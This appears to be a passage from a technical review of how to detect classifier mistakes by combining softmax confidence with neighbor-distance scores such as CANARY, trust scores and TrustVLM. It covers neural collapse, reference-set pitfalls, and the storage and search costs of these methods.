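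An input with a confidence of 0.90 and a typical feature score (s = μ) has a combined score of −0.10 × 1.05 = −0.105. At the same confidence, if s is three standard deviations below the mean, the score is −0.20, about the same as for a typical input with a confidence of 0.81. If s is six standard deviations below, the score is −2.1, lower than a typical input can get at any confidence.

The feature score has less effect on the most confident predictions because the formula multiplies by 1 − c. At a confidence of 0.9999, a feature score six standard deviations below the mean gives a combined score of −0.0021, which ranks above a typical input with a confidence of 0.99. An extremely confident mistake can therefore stay near the top of the ranking even if its features are very unusual.

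### Why class distance looks better than it is

Shin and Kim examined which feature information still matters once it is combined with confidence. They start from the fact that the gradient of confidence with respect to the 768 features is a single vector, so confidence does not change, to first order, when the features move slightly in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it. The last layer's 1,000 logits can preserve all 768 features, but the information is lost when softmax confidence reduces those logits to one number.

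Shin and Kim then varied three choices in the design of a distance score and measured the effect of each on its AUROC on ordinary ImageNet images:

- Measuring distance to examples of the predicted class, instead of to all training examples, raised the AUROC by 5.6 points.
- The choice of feature directions made a difference of 2.1 points.
- The choice of distance measure made a difference of 1.5 points.

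Shin and Kim then combined each distance score with softmax confidence. The advantage of using the predicted class shrank from 5.6 points to about 0.2 on every network. They call this conditional redundancy, because the distance to a class largely repeats information already in the confidence.

Distance to the predicted class can be a useful warning by itself yet add little to softmax confidence, because both can reflect the same ambiguity between classes. For example, a photograph of a bird that is halfway between a heron and a crane lies close to many training examples, so its distance to the nearest example of any class is ordinary. If the network labels it "heron", its larger than usual distance to the training herons is a useful warning. But the heron and crane logits are also close together, so the softmax confidence is already low.

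The predicted class still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual natural photographs that classifiers find especially hard. Combining confidence with distance to the predicted class beat confidence alone on every network. Using distance to all training examples instead gave a smaller gain, and for one vision transformer the combined score did worse than confidence alone. One possible reason is that some classes are more varied than others. Across the 1,000 classes, those with more spread-out features tended to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.64.

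### How CANARY computes a score

Shin and Kim built a method called CANARY from these findings. It needs no further training of the network, and works as follows:

1. It takes the training examples that the network classified correctly and finds the 512 directions in which their features vary most, using PCA.
2. It removes these directions from each feature vector. For a network with 768 features, a residual of 256 dimensions remains.
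3. It stores the residuals of the correctly classified training examples, grouped by class.
4. For a new input, it measures the distance from the input's residual to the 100th-nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
5. It converts the distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a greater distance.
6. It converts the softmax confidence to s_m, the share of the same images whose confidence is no higher.
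7. It combines the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

A higher S means a more reliable prediction. Using percentiles puts confidence and distance on the same scale. Shin and Kim chose w separately for each network, using only ordinary validation images. They picked the weight that gave the highest AUROC on one half of these images, checked it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits.

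In an invented example, the reference is 1,000 correctly classified validation images. Prediction P has confidence 0.93, and 400 of the images have confidence at or below that, so s_m is 0.40. Its neighbor distance is greater than that of 950 images, so s_r is 0.05. With w = 0.80, its score is 0.80 × ln 0.40 + 0.20 × ln 0.05 = −0.73 − 0.60 = −1.33. Prediction Q has lower confidence than P but a typical neighbor distance.

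| | Prediction P | Prediction Q |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| s_m | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| s_r | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Score at w = 0.80 | −1.33 | −1.07 |
| Score at w = 0.95 | −1.02 | −1.17 |

At w = 0.80, the long distance puts P below Q despite P's higher confidence, but at w = 0.95, P stays above Q. The formula also needs a small floor for s_r. Without one, an input farther away than every validation image would have s_r = 0, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, it would drop to the bottom of the ranking whatever its confidence.

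The residual step matters less than the method's rationale suggests. Shin and Kim argue that the main directions hold class information already in the confidence, so a useful score must remove them. But when they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. Their explanation is that the combination already discounts redundant information. If so, an ordinary class-distance score combined with confidence in the same way would do almost as well, and removing the directions mainly saves storage. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB, and the search adds about 50 microseconds per image.

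### The 385 comparisons

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five ImageNet networks under 77 kinds of distribution shift each, for 385 comparisons in all. Of the 77 shifts, 75 come from ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of artificial corruption at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the latter containing drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes. Shin and Kim also tested CANARY on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of real objects.

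CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 comparisons by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. The table shows its AUROC gains on a 100-point scale. The ImageNet-C column gives the range over four groups of corruptions.

| Network | AUROC of confidence on ordinary images | Weight w | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
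| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.31 to 0.51 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 1.24 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

Most of the gains are under two points, and for the first two networks they are close to zero. The count of 382 also overstates the evidence, because 375 of the 385 comparisons come from corrupted versions of the same validation images. The high weights help explain why CANARY almost never loses, since at w = 0.95 the combined score can reorder only predictions with similar confidence or very unusual features.

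The gains increase down the table as the AUROC of confidence on ordinary images falls. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, and it lets a user forecast roughly how much distance will help before collecting any shifted data. To check whether the type of network explained the pattern, they compared two copies of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. The average gain was 0.08 points for the copy whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.878, and 0.42 points for the copy at 0.865. The copies probably also had different features, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of confidence quality.

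Adding neighbor distance may help little even when softmax confidence performs poorly on shifted images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, and CANARY raised it only to 0.556. On CIFAR-100 with corruptions, the average gains for two convolutional networks were 0.45 and 0.11 points, and distance alone had an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.57.

It is unclear how much of CANARY's gain depends on neighbors. Shin and Kim compared it with 19 other scores, but not with the normalized logits that Cattelan and Silva used to fix how confidence ranked the predictions of some ImageNet classifiers. CANARY helps most on networks whose confidence ranks errors worst, and for some of them a similar adjustment might recover part of the gain without any stored examples.

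The comparison also tests the trust score on large modern networks. Averaged over the 77 shifts, the trust score's AUROC was 1.7 to 2.8 points below that of softmax confidence on the three networks that Shin and Kim highlight. It did better in some cases, such as ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-A, where it reached 0.734, compared with 0.698 for confidence and 0.712 for CANARY. By excess AURC, it matched or beat confidence in 130 of the 385 comparisons.

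SIRC with the residual score matched or beat confidence in 289 comparisons by excess AURC, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.039. It tied with CANARY on ResNet-50 but did worse on the other four networks.

CANARY was not always the best score where the gains were largest. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, a score that measures the distance to the boundary between classes, had a higher AUROC than both confidence and CANARY on all five networks. For ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.856 for fDBD, 0.827 for confidence and 0.829 for CANARY. But fDBD did worse than confidence on most of the corrupted images. A user who expects a shift like the one in ImageNet-R might prefer fDBD, but CANARY is safer when the kind of shift is unknown.

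Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident mistake on an input that looks typical of the wrong class. If the features of a crane photograph fall in the middle of those of heron photographs, both its confidence and its distance look normal.

### A combination that made the ranking worse

*ShiftGuard* is a smaller test with the opposite result. It combined three signals from one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: softmax confidence, the entropy of the softmax probabilities (higher when they are more spread out), and the distance from an input to the average features of its predicted class. The weights came from a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 images, 76 of which the network had misclassified. The test set had 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 708.

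| Score | AUROC | AURC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 | 0.0086 | 8 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 0.0086 | 8 |
| Distance to class average | 0.8224 | 0.0185 | 48 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 0.0136 | 34 |

Adding distance cut the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814 and raised the AURC by 59%. The harm was concentrated among the predictions scored as most reliable, which a system would accept without checking. When the system accepted 90% of the predictions, the two combinations let through almost the same number of errors, 282 and 286.

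The author also chose cut-offs that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions. With 1,000 labelled images to set the cut-off, the system could accept 84.8% of the test images using entropy alone and 80.6% using all three signals. With only 250 labelled images, no cut-off for the three-signal score met the guarantee, so the system would have had to reject every image, whereas it could still accept 70.8% using entropy alone.

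The drop in AUROC is too large to come from the choice of test images. Resampling them 2,000 times gave a 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.9 points for the drop. But the experiment used one dataset, one type of network and one training run, and resampling test images doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. It also included no shifted images, which supplied nearly all of CANARY's evidence. The experiment measured distance to a single average point per class, not to neighbors, and computed each average from only 86 to 98 images. The result is good evidence that combining scores carelessly can do harm, but weak evidence about neighbor scores.

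### Why fitting the weights does not protect the ranking

Extra information cannot make the best possible combination worse, so *ShiftGuard*'s loss must come from the form of the combined score or from how the regression set its weights. The author offers three explanations but tested none of them. Two are that distance may largely repeat confidence, although their rank correlation was only about 0.39, and that the distance to a class average may be a weak signal. Neither would by itself explain a loss, because a good combination would give the distance little or no weight.

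The third explanation is that logistic regression is fitted to make its estimated error probabilities match the data, while the AUROC depends only on their order. The three-signal score had a slightly lower calibration error than confidence and entropy together (1.9% against 2.6%), but it ranked the errors much worse.

Ordinary variation in neighbor distance can change the order of the most confident predictions when a logistic regression combines distance with softmax confidence. As a simplified example, suppose the regression uses two standardized signals, the doubt (one minus the confidence) with a weight of 2 and the distance with a weight of 0.6. The standard deviation of confidence on the fitting images was 0.074. Two predictions with confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99 differ a hundredfold in doubt but by only 0.0099 / 0.074 = 0.13 standard deviations, which changes the regression's output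 by 0.27. A difference of 0.45 standard deviations in distance changes it by the same amount.

Fitting the regression does little to prevent this, because moving a correct prediction's estimated error probability from 0.1% to 0.5% hardly affects how well the probabilities fit the data. It does change the ranking if the prediction drops below some of the errors. In a network that is right 93% of the time, thousands of correct predictions have estimated error probabilities in this range.

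CANARY avoids both problems. It uses percentiles, which spread out the crowded confidences, so 0.9999 and 0.99 may fall at the 70th and 25th percentiles even though they are almost equal. It also chooses the weight that directly maximizes AUROC. Because w = 1 gives the same ranking as confidence, the best weight cannot do worse than confidence alone on the images used for tuning.

These safeguards still depend on the quality of the extra score. Shin and Kim applied the same percentiles and formula to a different signal, which measures how unusual an input's features are regardless of its class. By itself, this signal had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.75. They tested two versions of it on four networks, and in six of the eight cases, combining it with confidence ranked errors worse than confidence alone, by up to 2.7 points. Multiplying confidence by the signal's percentile instead lowered the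 AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 points on every network.

Tuning a weight also requires enough errors. ViT-B/16 misclassifies about 7,750 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so each half used for tuning contains nearly 3,900 errors. *ShiftGuard*'s fitting set had 76 errors, and with so few, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.92 is about two points. Comparing two scores on the same images is more precise, but CANARY's typical gain on a good classifier is a few tenths of a point, which would still be very hard to detect.

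## How the feature space and the stored examples make neighbor scores fail

CANARY and *ShiftGuard* both measure distance in the classifier's own features, and this reliance on the classifier is the main weakness of such scores. When the classifier places an input among examples of the wrong class, as with the blurred cat among the dogs, the wrong prediction is scored as reliable.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf" with 0.98 confidence. The table compares the classifier's last layer with an independent encoder, a network that also turns images into vectors but was trained on other data or for another task.

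| Feature space | Distance to nearest wolf | Distance to nearest dog | Trust score for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's last layer | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Independent encoder | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

The wrong label, wolf, looks well supported in the classifier's own features, but in the encoder's features a dog is closer to the input than any wolf, which is a reason to doubt the label.

An encoder helps only if its mistakes differ from the classifier's. Take a two-class task in which the classifier is right on 90 of 100 inputs, the encoder's nearest class is right on 85, and a person checks every input on which they disagree. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the person sees 8.5 of the classifier's 10 errors on average, plus 13.5 correct predictions. If the encoder is still right on 85 inputs but repeats 7 of the classifier's 10 errors, the person sees only 3 of them, plus 8 correct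 predictions.

### Neural collapse

Long training makes it more likely that the last layer confirms mistakes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks fitted almost every training image. They observed a pattern that they call neural collapse:

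- The features of training examples in the same class shrink towards the class average.
- The class averages spread out evenly, at equal angles and equal distances from the overall average.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest average.

The share of test images on which the network and the nearest-average rule disagreed also fell towards zero as training went on. But the networks still made many mistakes. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 reached 89.4% accuracy, or about 1,056 errors in 10,000 images. If it disagreed with the rule on 1% of those images, at least 956 of the errors would lie closest to the average of the wrongly predicted class.

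In the fully collapsed state, softmax confidence also depends directly on distance. The algebra that Papyan and colleagues use to derive the nearest-average rule gives

z_a − z_b = (β/2) · (d_b² − d_a²)

Here z_a and z_b are the logits of two classes, d_a and d_b are the input's distances to the class averages, and β is a positive constant. For the husky, the squared distances are 4 and 64. With β = 0.13, the wolf logit leads by 3.9, so the confidence is 0.98. The confidence and the trust score of 4.0 are both computed from the same two distances.

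The trust score still contains some information that the confidence lacks. Suppose the husky also lies 10 units from the class averages in a direction in which they do not differ. This adds 100 to both squared distances, so the logit gap and the confidence stay the same. The distances become 10.2 and 12.8, and the trust score falls from 4.0 to 1.3. CANARY removes the main feature directions to find this kind of information. But the extra distance can only move the trust score towards 1. A score below 1 would mean that another class average is closer, and the network would then have predicted that class.

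*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that in real networks the deepest features usually vary less within a class than intermediate ones, but do not collapse exactly. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists labels without noise and training towards zero loss among the conditions for collapse. Papyan and colleagues also used equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so many practical networks have probably collapsed less than theirs. However, *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers have seen a trend towards collapse in many kinds of network before the training loss gets close to zero.

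In the last layer of the network in *ShiftGuard*, wrong predictions lay farther from the average of the predicted class than correct ones did, with a mean standardized distance of 0.71 against 0.56. The two groups overlapped, though, and distance ranked the errors much worse than confidence did. The most common mistakes were dogs labelled "cat" (67) and cats labelled "dog" (66), which together made up 19% of the errors.

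### Why training examples can be poor references

Training pulls the stored examples towards their class averages, but new inputs get no such pull. Suppose training images of dogs lie at a distance of about 0.5 from their average, new dog images that the network recognizes lie about 2 away, and cat images that it mistakes for dogs lie about 3 away. A cut-off based on the training distances would reject nearly all the new images, including the dogs that the network recognized.

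The labels of training examples are also less informative in the last layer. A network that has memorized a photograph of a husky mislabeled "wolf" has moved it among the wolves. Its neighbors there are also labeled "wolf", so a filter that flags disagreement between neighbors would miss it. In an independent encoder, the same photograph would probably still lie among the dogs, where the filter could find it.

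Held-out examples avoid the pull because the network never fitted them. *ShiftGuard* used as references the 931 of 1,000 held-out images that the network classified correctly. Its distance score was still weak, so held-out references alone do not solve the problem. *ShiftGuard* did not repeat the test with training images as references, so it is unknown how much the held-out images helped.

### Choosing another feature space

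Using features other than the last layer's makes a neighbor score more independent of the classifier, but those features separate the classes less well. Jiang and colleagues note in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that the trust score works with any representation, including raw inputs and features learned without labels.

| Feature space | Advantage | Main weakness | Evidence against softmax confidence |
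|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Independent of the classifier | On images, lighting and position can outweigh the subject | Better for simple classifiers on some tables of measurements |
| Early layers | Less tied to the final label | Similar colors or textures can count as similarity | Little direct evidence |
| Last layer | Separates the classes best | Repeats the classifier's mistakes | Usually worse alone on images, with small gains in careful combinations |
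| Several layers | Can show where the features changed class | Needs more computation | Worse on ordinary errors, better on some attacks |
| Independent encoder | Can make different mistakes | Needs a second network | No direct comparison on errors |

In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) tested six separate encoders with six classifiers trained on ImageNet. Five of the encoders, from the DINO family, were trained without labels. The sixth, MobileNet-V2, was trained on the same labelled images as the classifiers.

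Kazanskii and Kasianov's method, Embedding Density, stores every ImageNet training image as a vector from one encoder. For a new image, it accepts the classifier's prediction if at least N stored images lie within a distance L. They tuned N and L on 75% of ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same classes, and tested the method on the other 25% and on about 10,000 ObjectNet images.

They measured how much accuracy rises as the system accepts fewer predictions, using the normalized confidence gain. A gain of 0 means no improvement over accepting everything, and a gain of 1 means every accepted prediction is correct. The table shows their results for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer. The accuracies in brackets are calculated from the gains and approximate the average accuracy as the share of predictions accepted varies from 10% to 100%.

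| Encoder | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every prediction | 0 (70%) | 0 (27%) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.19 (75%) | 0.04 (30%) |
| DINO-V1 ViT-B/16 | 0.39 (81%) | 0.08 (33%) |
| DINO-V2 ViT-B/14 | 0.45 (83%) | 0.21 (43%) |
| Combination of encoders | 0.36 (81%) | 0.14 (37%) |

DINO-V2, which was trained on 142 million images, did best. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute most of its advantage over DINO-V1 to its broader training data. MobileNet-V2 may have scored low because an encoder trained on the classifier's own labels makes mistakes similar to the classifier's. Its small size could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The ObjectNet results are uncertain because the gain of 0.21 had a standard deviation of 0.15 across three groups of classes.

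These gains do not show that distance beats softmax confidence, because Kazanskii and Kasianov did not measure the gain from filtering by confidence. They compared the two only on distinguishing ImageNet images from images in the other datasets. One of their baselines, ODIN, adds two adjustments to softmax confidence, but the best settings for their ResNet-101 turned both off, leaving plain softmax confidence. Its AUROC was 0.62 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.89 on ObjectNet, compared with 0.59 and 0.85 for Embedding Density. The two scores also used different networks, so Kazanskii and Kasianov warn against treating this as a controlled comparison.

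Embedding Density also ignores the stored labels. It would accept the husky labelled "wolf" if the photograph lay close to enough stored images, even if they all showed dogs. A fairer test of the husky argument would compute the trust score for one classifier twice, once in its own features and once in an independent encoder's, and compare the errors each version catches. Kazanskii and Kasianov did not run that test, so the case for an independent encoder still rests mostly on argument.

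### What several layers can reveal

Earlier layers may still place a misclassified input near the right class, which is the idea behind deep kNN and the layer-agreement score of Capelli and colleagues. The layer-agreement score was worse than softmax confidence at ranking ordinary CIFAR-100 errors but much better on some adversarial attacks.

| Attack | VGG16, softmax | VGG16, layers | ViT-B/16, softmax | ViT-B/16, layers |
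|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The table gives the AUROC for detecting attacked images. BIM and PGD cause the network to make confident mistakes, so softmax confidence does little better than chance. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool change an image just enough to flip the label, so the network's confidence is low and softmax confidence detects these attacks well.

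The BIM and PGD results show that other layers can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the final output. Few ordinary errors seem to be detectable this way, since the layer score did not beat confidence on them. An ordinary photo of a husky may resemble the stored photos of wolves from the first layers onwards, especially if they share a snowy background.

The layer score also has a modest advantage over softmax confidence when the kind of problem is unknown. Capelli and colleagues set one cut-off that accepted 95% of correct predictions on ordinary images, then applied it to corrupted, unfamiliar and attacked images. On average, both scores missed more than half of these images. The layer score accepted 60% of them for VGG16 and 53% for ViT-B/16, while softmax confidence accepted 63% and 60%.

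### Wrong labels in the reference set

Neighbor scores are unreliable even in a good feature space if the stored examples are wrong. The trust score is especially sensitive because it depends on single examples. Suppose an encoder places a photograph of a dog among 50 stored dogs, and 2% of the stored labels are wrong at random. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 has another label, and the trust score for the correct label "dog" could then fall close to 1. Conformity over the same 50 neighbors would fall only to 0.98 on average.

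Density filtering may keep a mislabelled dog if the class it is labelled as lies nearby in the feature space. The filter that compares each example's label with its neighbors' labels could find it, but Jiang and colleagues did not test that filter. The 2% example is a calculation, not a measurement. Measuring the real loss would require adding wrong labels to a reference set and recording the change in AUROC.

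### Rare classes and small subgroups

When a class has few stored examples, even correctly classified inputs look far from it. If the examples spread over d independent directions, the typical distance to the nearest one scales as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. With d = 5, this distance is about 2.5 times as large for a class with 20 examples as for the same class with 2,000. A correct prediction that would have a trust score of 2.0 with 2,000 examples then gets 0.8 with 20, which looks like an error.

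Scores that count neighbor labels have a similar limit. If the method uses k = 50 neighbors and the class has only 20 stored examples, conformity cannot exceed 0.4, however typical the input is. A smaller k avoids this limit but makes each wrong label matter more. A shortage within a subgroup is harder to notice because the class as a whole may look large enough. For example, a reference set may contain 2,000 examples labeled "dog" but only five huskies.

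The evidence on neural collapse also doesn't cover rare classes. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class in a dataset. Xiong and colleagues tested a dataset with many rare species, but they measured calibration rather than neural collapse.

### Shared backgrounds and outdated data

Adding more examples does not help if they all share the same misleading feature. If every stored photograph of a wolf shows snow and every stored photograph of a dog shows grass, an encoder that responds to backgrounds may place a husky on snow closer to the wolves than to the dogs. Storing 100 photographs of wolves on snow instead of ten makes the wrong label look even better supported. Adding photographs of dogs on snow would help more.

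The closest experiment is the ObjectNet test, because ObjectNet's images vary by design in background, viewpoint and object position. The gain for DeiT-Base with DINO-V2 was less than half the gain on ImageNet-V2. But the classifier was also much less accurate on ObjectNet, and several properties of the images changed at once, so the test cannot show how much of the drop in gain came from backgrounds.

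Neighbor scores can also fail when the stored examples are outdated. If a bank's reference set contains only fraud from before criminals changed their methods, a new fraudulent payment may lie close to old legitimate ones and get a high support score. The bank can add new labelled cases to the reference set without retraining the classifier, which is a practical advantage over softmax confidence. But the update may do little if the classifier's features do not separate the new kind of fraud from legitimate payments.

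Jiang and colleagues suggest using trust scores to monitor classifiers for distribution shift, and Kazanskii and Kasianov suggest something similar for Embedding Density. Neither group tested a reference set that aged over time, so the benefit of updating the set regularly has been argued but not demonstrated.

### Storage and search

Storing examples takes memory in proportion to their number and vector length. A DINO-V2 vector has 768 numbers and takes about 3 KB, so the 1.28 million ImageNet training images need about 3.8 GB. Kazanskii and Kasianov also store density statistics, which brings the total to about 8 GB.

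Computing the vector takes much longer than searching for its neighbors. On a laptop processor, the encoder took about 0.05 seconds per image and the search took 0.003 seconds. Extracting features with a ResNet-101 took about as long as running the encoder, so adding it as an independent check roughly doubles the time per image. Kazanskii and Kasianov report that encoding the whole training set took 39 hours, about twice as long as 0.05 seconds per image would give.

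Scores based on the classifier's own last layer don't need the second network. *ShiftGuard* stores only one average per class, and its combined score added 0.008 milliseconds per image to the classifier's 0.268. Using several layers takes more computation. On a GPU, the method of Capelli and colleagues added 2.8 times the classifier's running time for VGG16 and 0.95 times for ViT-B/16, mostly to compress the activations.

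Approximate search, such as the hashing in deep kNN, sometimes misses the true nearest neighbor, so the distance it returns can be too long but never too short. If the search misses the closest dog at distance 3 and finds one at 3.9, the husky's trust score rises from 0.6 to 0.78, which weakens the warning. If it misses the closest example of the predicted class, the score falls and a correct prediction may look doubtful. A score that counts labels among 50 neighbors hardly changes when the search misses one of them.

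When Kazanskii and Kasianov used approximate search, the share of predictions accepted sometimes fell slightly as the distance limit L increased, although a larger limit should always accept at least as many. They did not compare how well the scores rank errors under approximate and exact search. Jiang and colleagues suggested approximate search but did not test it. They also reduced the vectors from 512 numbers to 20, which cuts storage by 96%, and the results barely changed.

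Storing fewer examples saves memory but increases the distance to the nearest neighbor. With d = 10, keeping a random tenth of the examples increases it by about 26%. If every class shrinks by the same factor, the average ratio between distances changes little, although individual ratios become noisier. A class with 20 examples would keep only about two, so setting a minimum number per class is safer. In a strongly collapsed last layer, the examples of a class have nearly identical features, so discarding most of them should lose little. An independent encoder preserves more of the variation within each class, so its reference set is harder to shrink.

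## Support from training data in vision-language and language models

The neighbor scores described so far need stored training examples labelled with the classes the classifier chooses among. Large pretrained models usually have no such reference set. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, using 400 million image-text pairs without class labels. Many companies keep the training text of their language models secret. Researchers have tried three substitutes: a few labelled example images, the smaller dataset used to adapt a model to a task, and counts of names in a public collection of web text.

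### A few labelled images per class

CLIP turns pictures and sentences into vectors in one feature space. To classify a picture, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and the model compares the picture with every sentence by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. CLIP then divides the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 and applies the softmax, so a small lead in similarity produces high confidence. For example, if dog and seaplane are the only classes, and a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.23 to the seaplane sentence and 0.21 to the dog sentence, CLIP classifies it as a seaplane with a confidence of 0.88.

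Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, start from the observation that CLIP places pictures and sentences in separate regions of the space. Two classes may therefore be easier to tell apart by comparing pictures with pictures. In their example, the margin between dogs and seaplanes is 0.13 when CLIP compares pictures with text and 0.29 when it compares pictures with each other. Their score, TrustVLM, uses both comparisons:

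1. It takes 16 labelled images of each class, computes their vectors with an image encoder and averages them into one prototype per class.
2. CLIP classifies the new image from the class names, which gives a prediction and a softmax confidence.
3. The image encoder computes a vector for the new image, and TrustVLM measures its cosine similarity to the prototype of the predicted class.
4. The score is the sum of the confidence and this similarity.

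If the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.15 to the seaplane prototype, its score is 0.88 + 0.15 = 1.03. A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.60 scores 1.40, so the error ranks below it. Unlike the trust score, TrustVLM ignores the other classes' prototypes. A correctly classified picture from a very varied class may therefore look poorly supported because it lies far from its class average.

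The encoder can be CLIP's own or a separate network. Dong and colleagues tried DINO-V2 and MoCo v2, both trained without class labels. The table gives the AUROC (out of 100) for detecting CLIP's errors on six of their ten specialized datasets, along with the average over all ten.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | With CLIP's encoder | With MoCo v2 | With DINO-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
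| Flowers | 67% | 85.9 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 95.1 |
| Satellite images | 42% | 76.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Scenes | 63% | 77.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| Aircraft models | 24% | 72.6 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| Car models | 66% | 82.0 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| Pets | 88% | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Average of ten | 64% | 82.2 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.0 |

This test compares softmax confidence with a score from an independent encoder on the same errors, which Kazanskii and Kasianov did not do. Using an independent encoder did not help much by itself, since MoCo v2 did slightly worse on average than CLIP's own encoder. DINO-V2 did best on average, probably because it separates most of these classes better, although it added almost nothing for car models and pets.

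With DINO-V2, image similarity alone had an average AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.82 for softmax confidence. The sum of the two reached 0.870, so image similarity adds information that confidence lacks. In *ShiftGuard*, by contrast, adding the distance to a class average made the ranking worse. One difference is that CLIP never trained on these classes, so its confidence leaves more room for improvement than the confidence in *ShiftGuard*, which had an AUROC of 0.92.

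The method needs few images. On the flowers, three random draws of one image per class gave AUROCs between 93.5 and 94.0, far above the 85.9 for confidence. The wording of the class sentences also matters. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing "a photo of" with "an image of" raised TrustVLM's AUROC from 90.5 to 93.4. That 2.9-point gain is nearly as large as TrustVLM's 3.5-point advantage over confidence with the original wording, and Dong and colleagues do not report how the new wording affects confidence alone.

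TrustVLM works better when its example images resemble the images it is tested on. On ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, TrustVLM raised the average AUROC from 81.1 to 83.2 when its prototypes came from the same dataset as the test images, but only from 81.2 to 82.2 when they all came from ordinary ImageNet photographs. With these ImageNet prototypes, AUROC on ImageNet-A, the set of unusual photographs, fell slightly from 76.1 to 75.9.

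Dong and colleagues also tested TrustVLM on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Their score beat confidence by 3.2 points with prototypes from the test data, but its lead shrank with prototypes from the training data, in which background and bird type are correlated.

The labelled images are more useful for improving the predictions than for scoring them. Dong and colleagues also used the prototypes to help predict the class, which raised average accuracy from 64% to 76%. The table shows the results of each use of the images, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

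| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with softmax confidence | 64% | 82.2 | 189 |
| CLIP with TrustVLM score | 64% | 87.0 | 168 |
| Prototypes also vote on the class | 76% | 84.3 | 112 |

Using the prototypes to help predict the class worsened the ranking but greatly reduced the number of errors, so the AURC fell by a third. With 16 labelled images per class, it may therefore be worth changing the classifier before adding a score to it. *Tip-Adapter*, an earlier method that also uses labelled images to adjust CLIP's predictions, reached 72% accuracy, and its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 82.9.

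### Neighbors in the fine-tuning data

A language model adapted to a classification task has two training sets. The pretraining text is huge, but the fine-tuning set, which teaches the task, is small enough to store with its labels. Hashimoto and colleagues used 25,000 film reviews for one task and about 393,000 sentence pairs for another. The weight that multiplies the logits in their method is

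W = (α/K) · Σ exp(−d_k / τ) + λ · (S/K + b)

Here d_k is the distance to the k-th of K neighbors, and S is the number of neighbors with the predicted label. The method fits α, τ, λ and b by minimizing the loss on validation data.

In an invented example, a two-class model gives the predicted class a logit lead of 4, for a confidence of 0.98. The input's four neighbors lie at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the parameters are α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1. If all four neighbors have the predicted label, W is 0.79 and the confidence falls to 0.96. If only one does, W is 0.42 and the confidence falls to 0.84.

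The method improved the calibration of the confidence scores much more than their ranking of errors. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent. The restaurant reviews and the second set of sentence pairs come from different sources than the fine-tuning data.

| Test data | Softmax confidence | After temperature scaling | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
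| Restaurant reviews | 4.7 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
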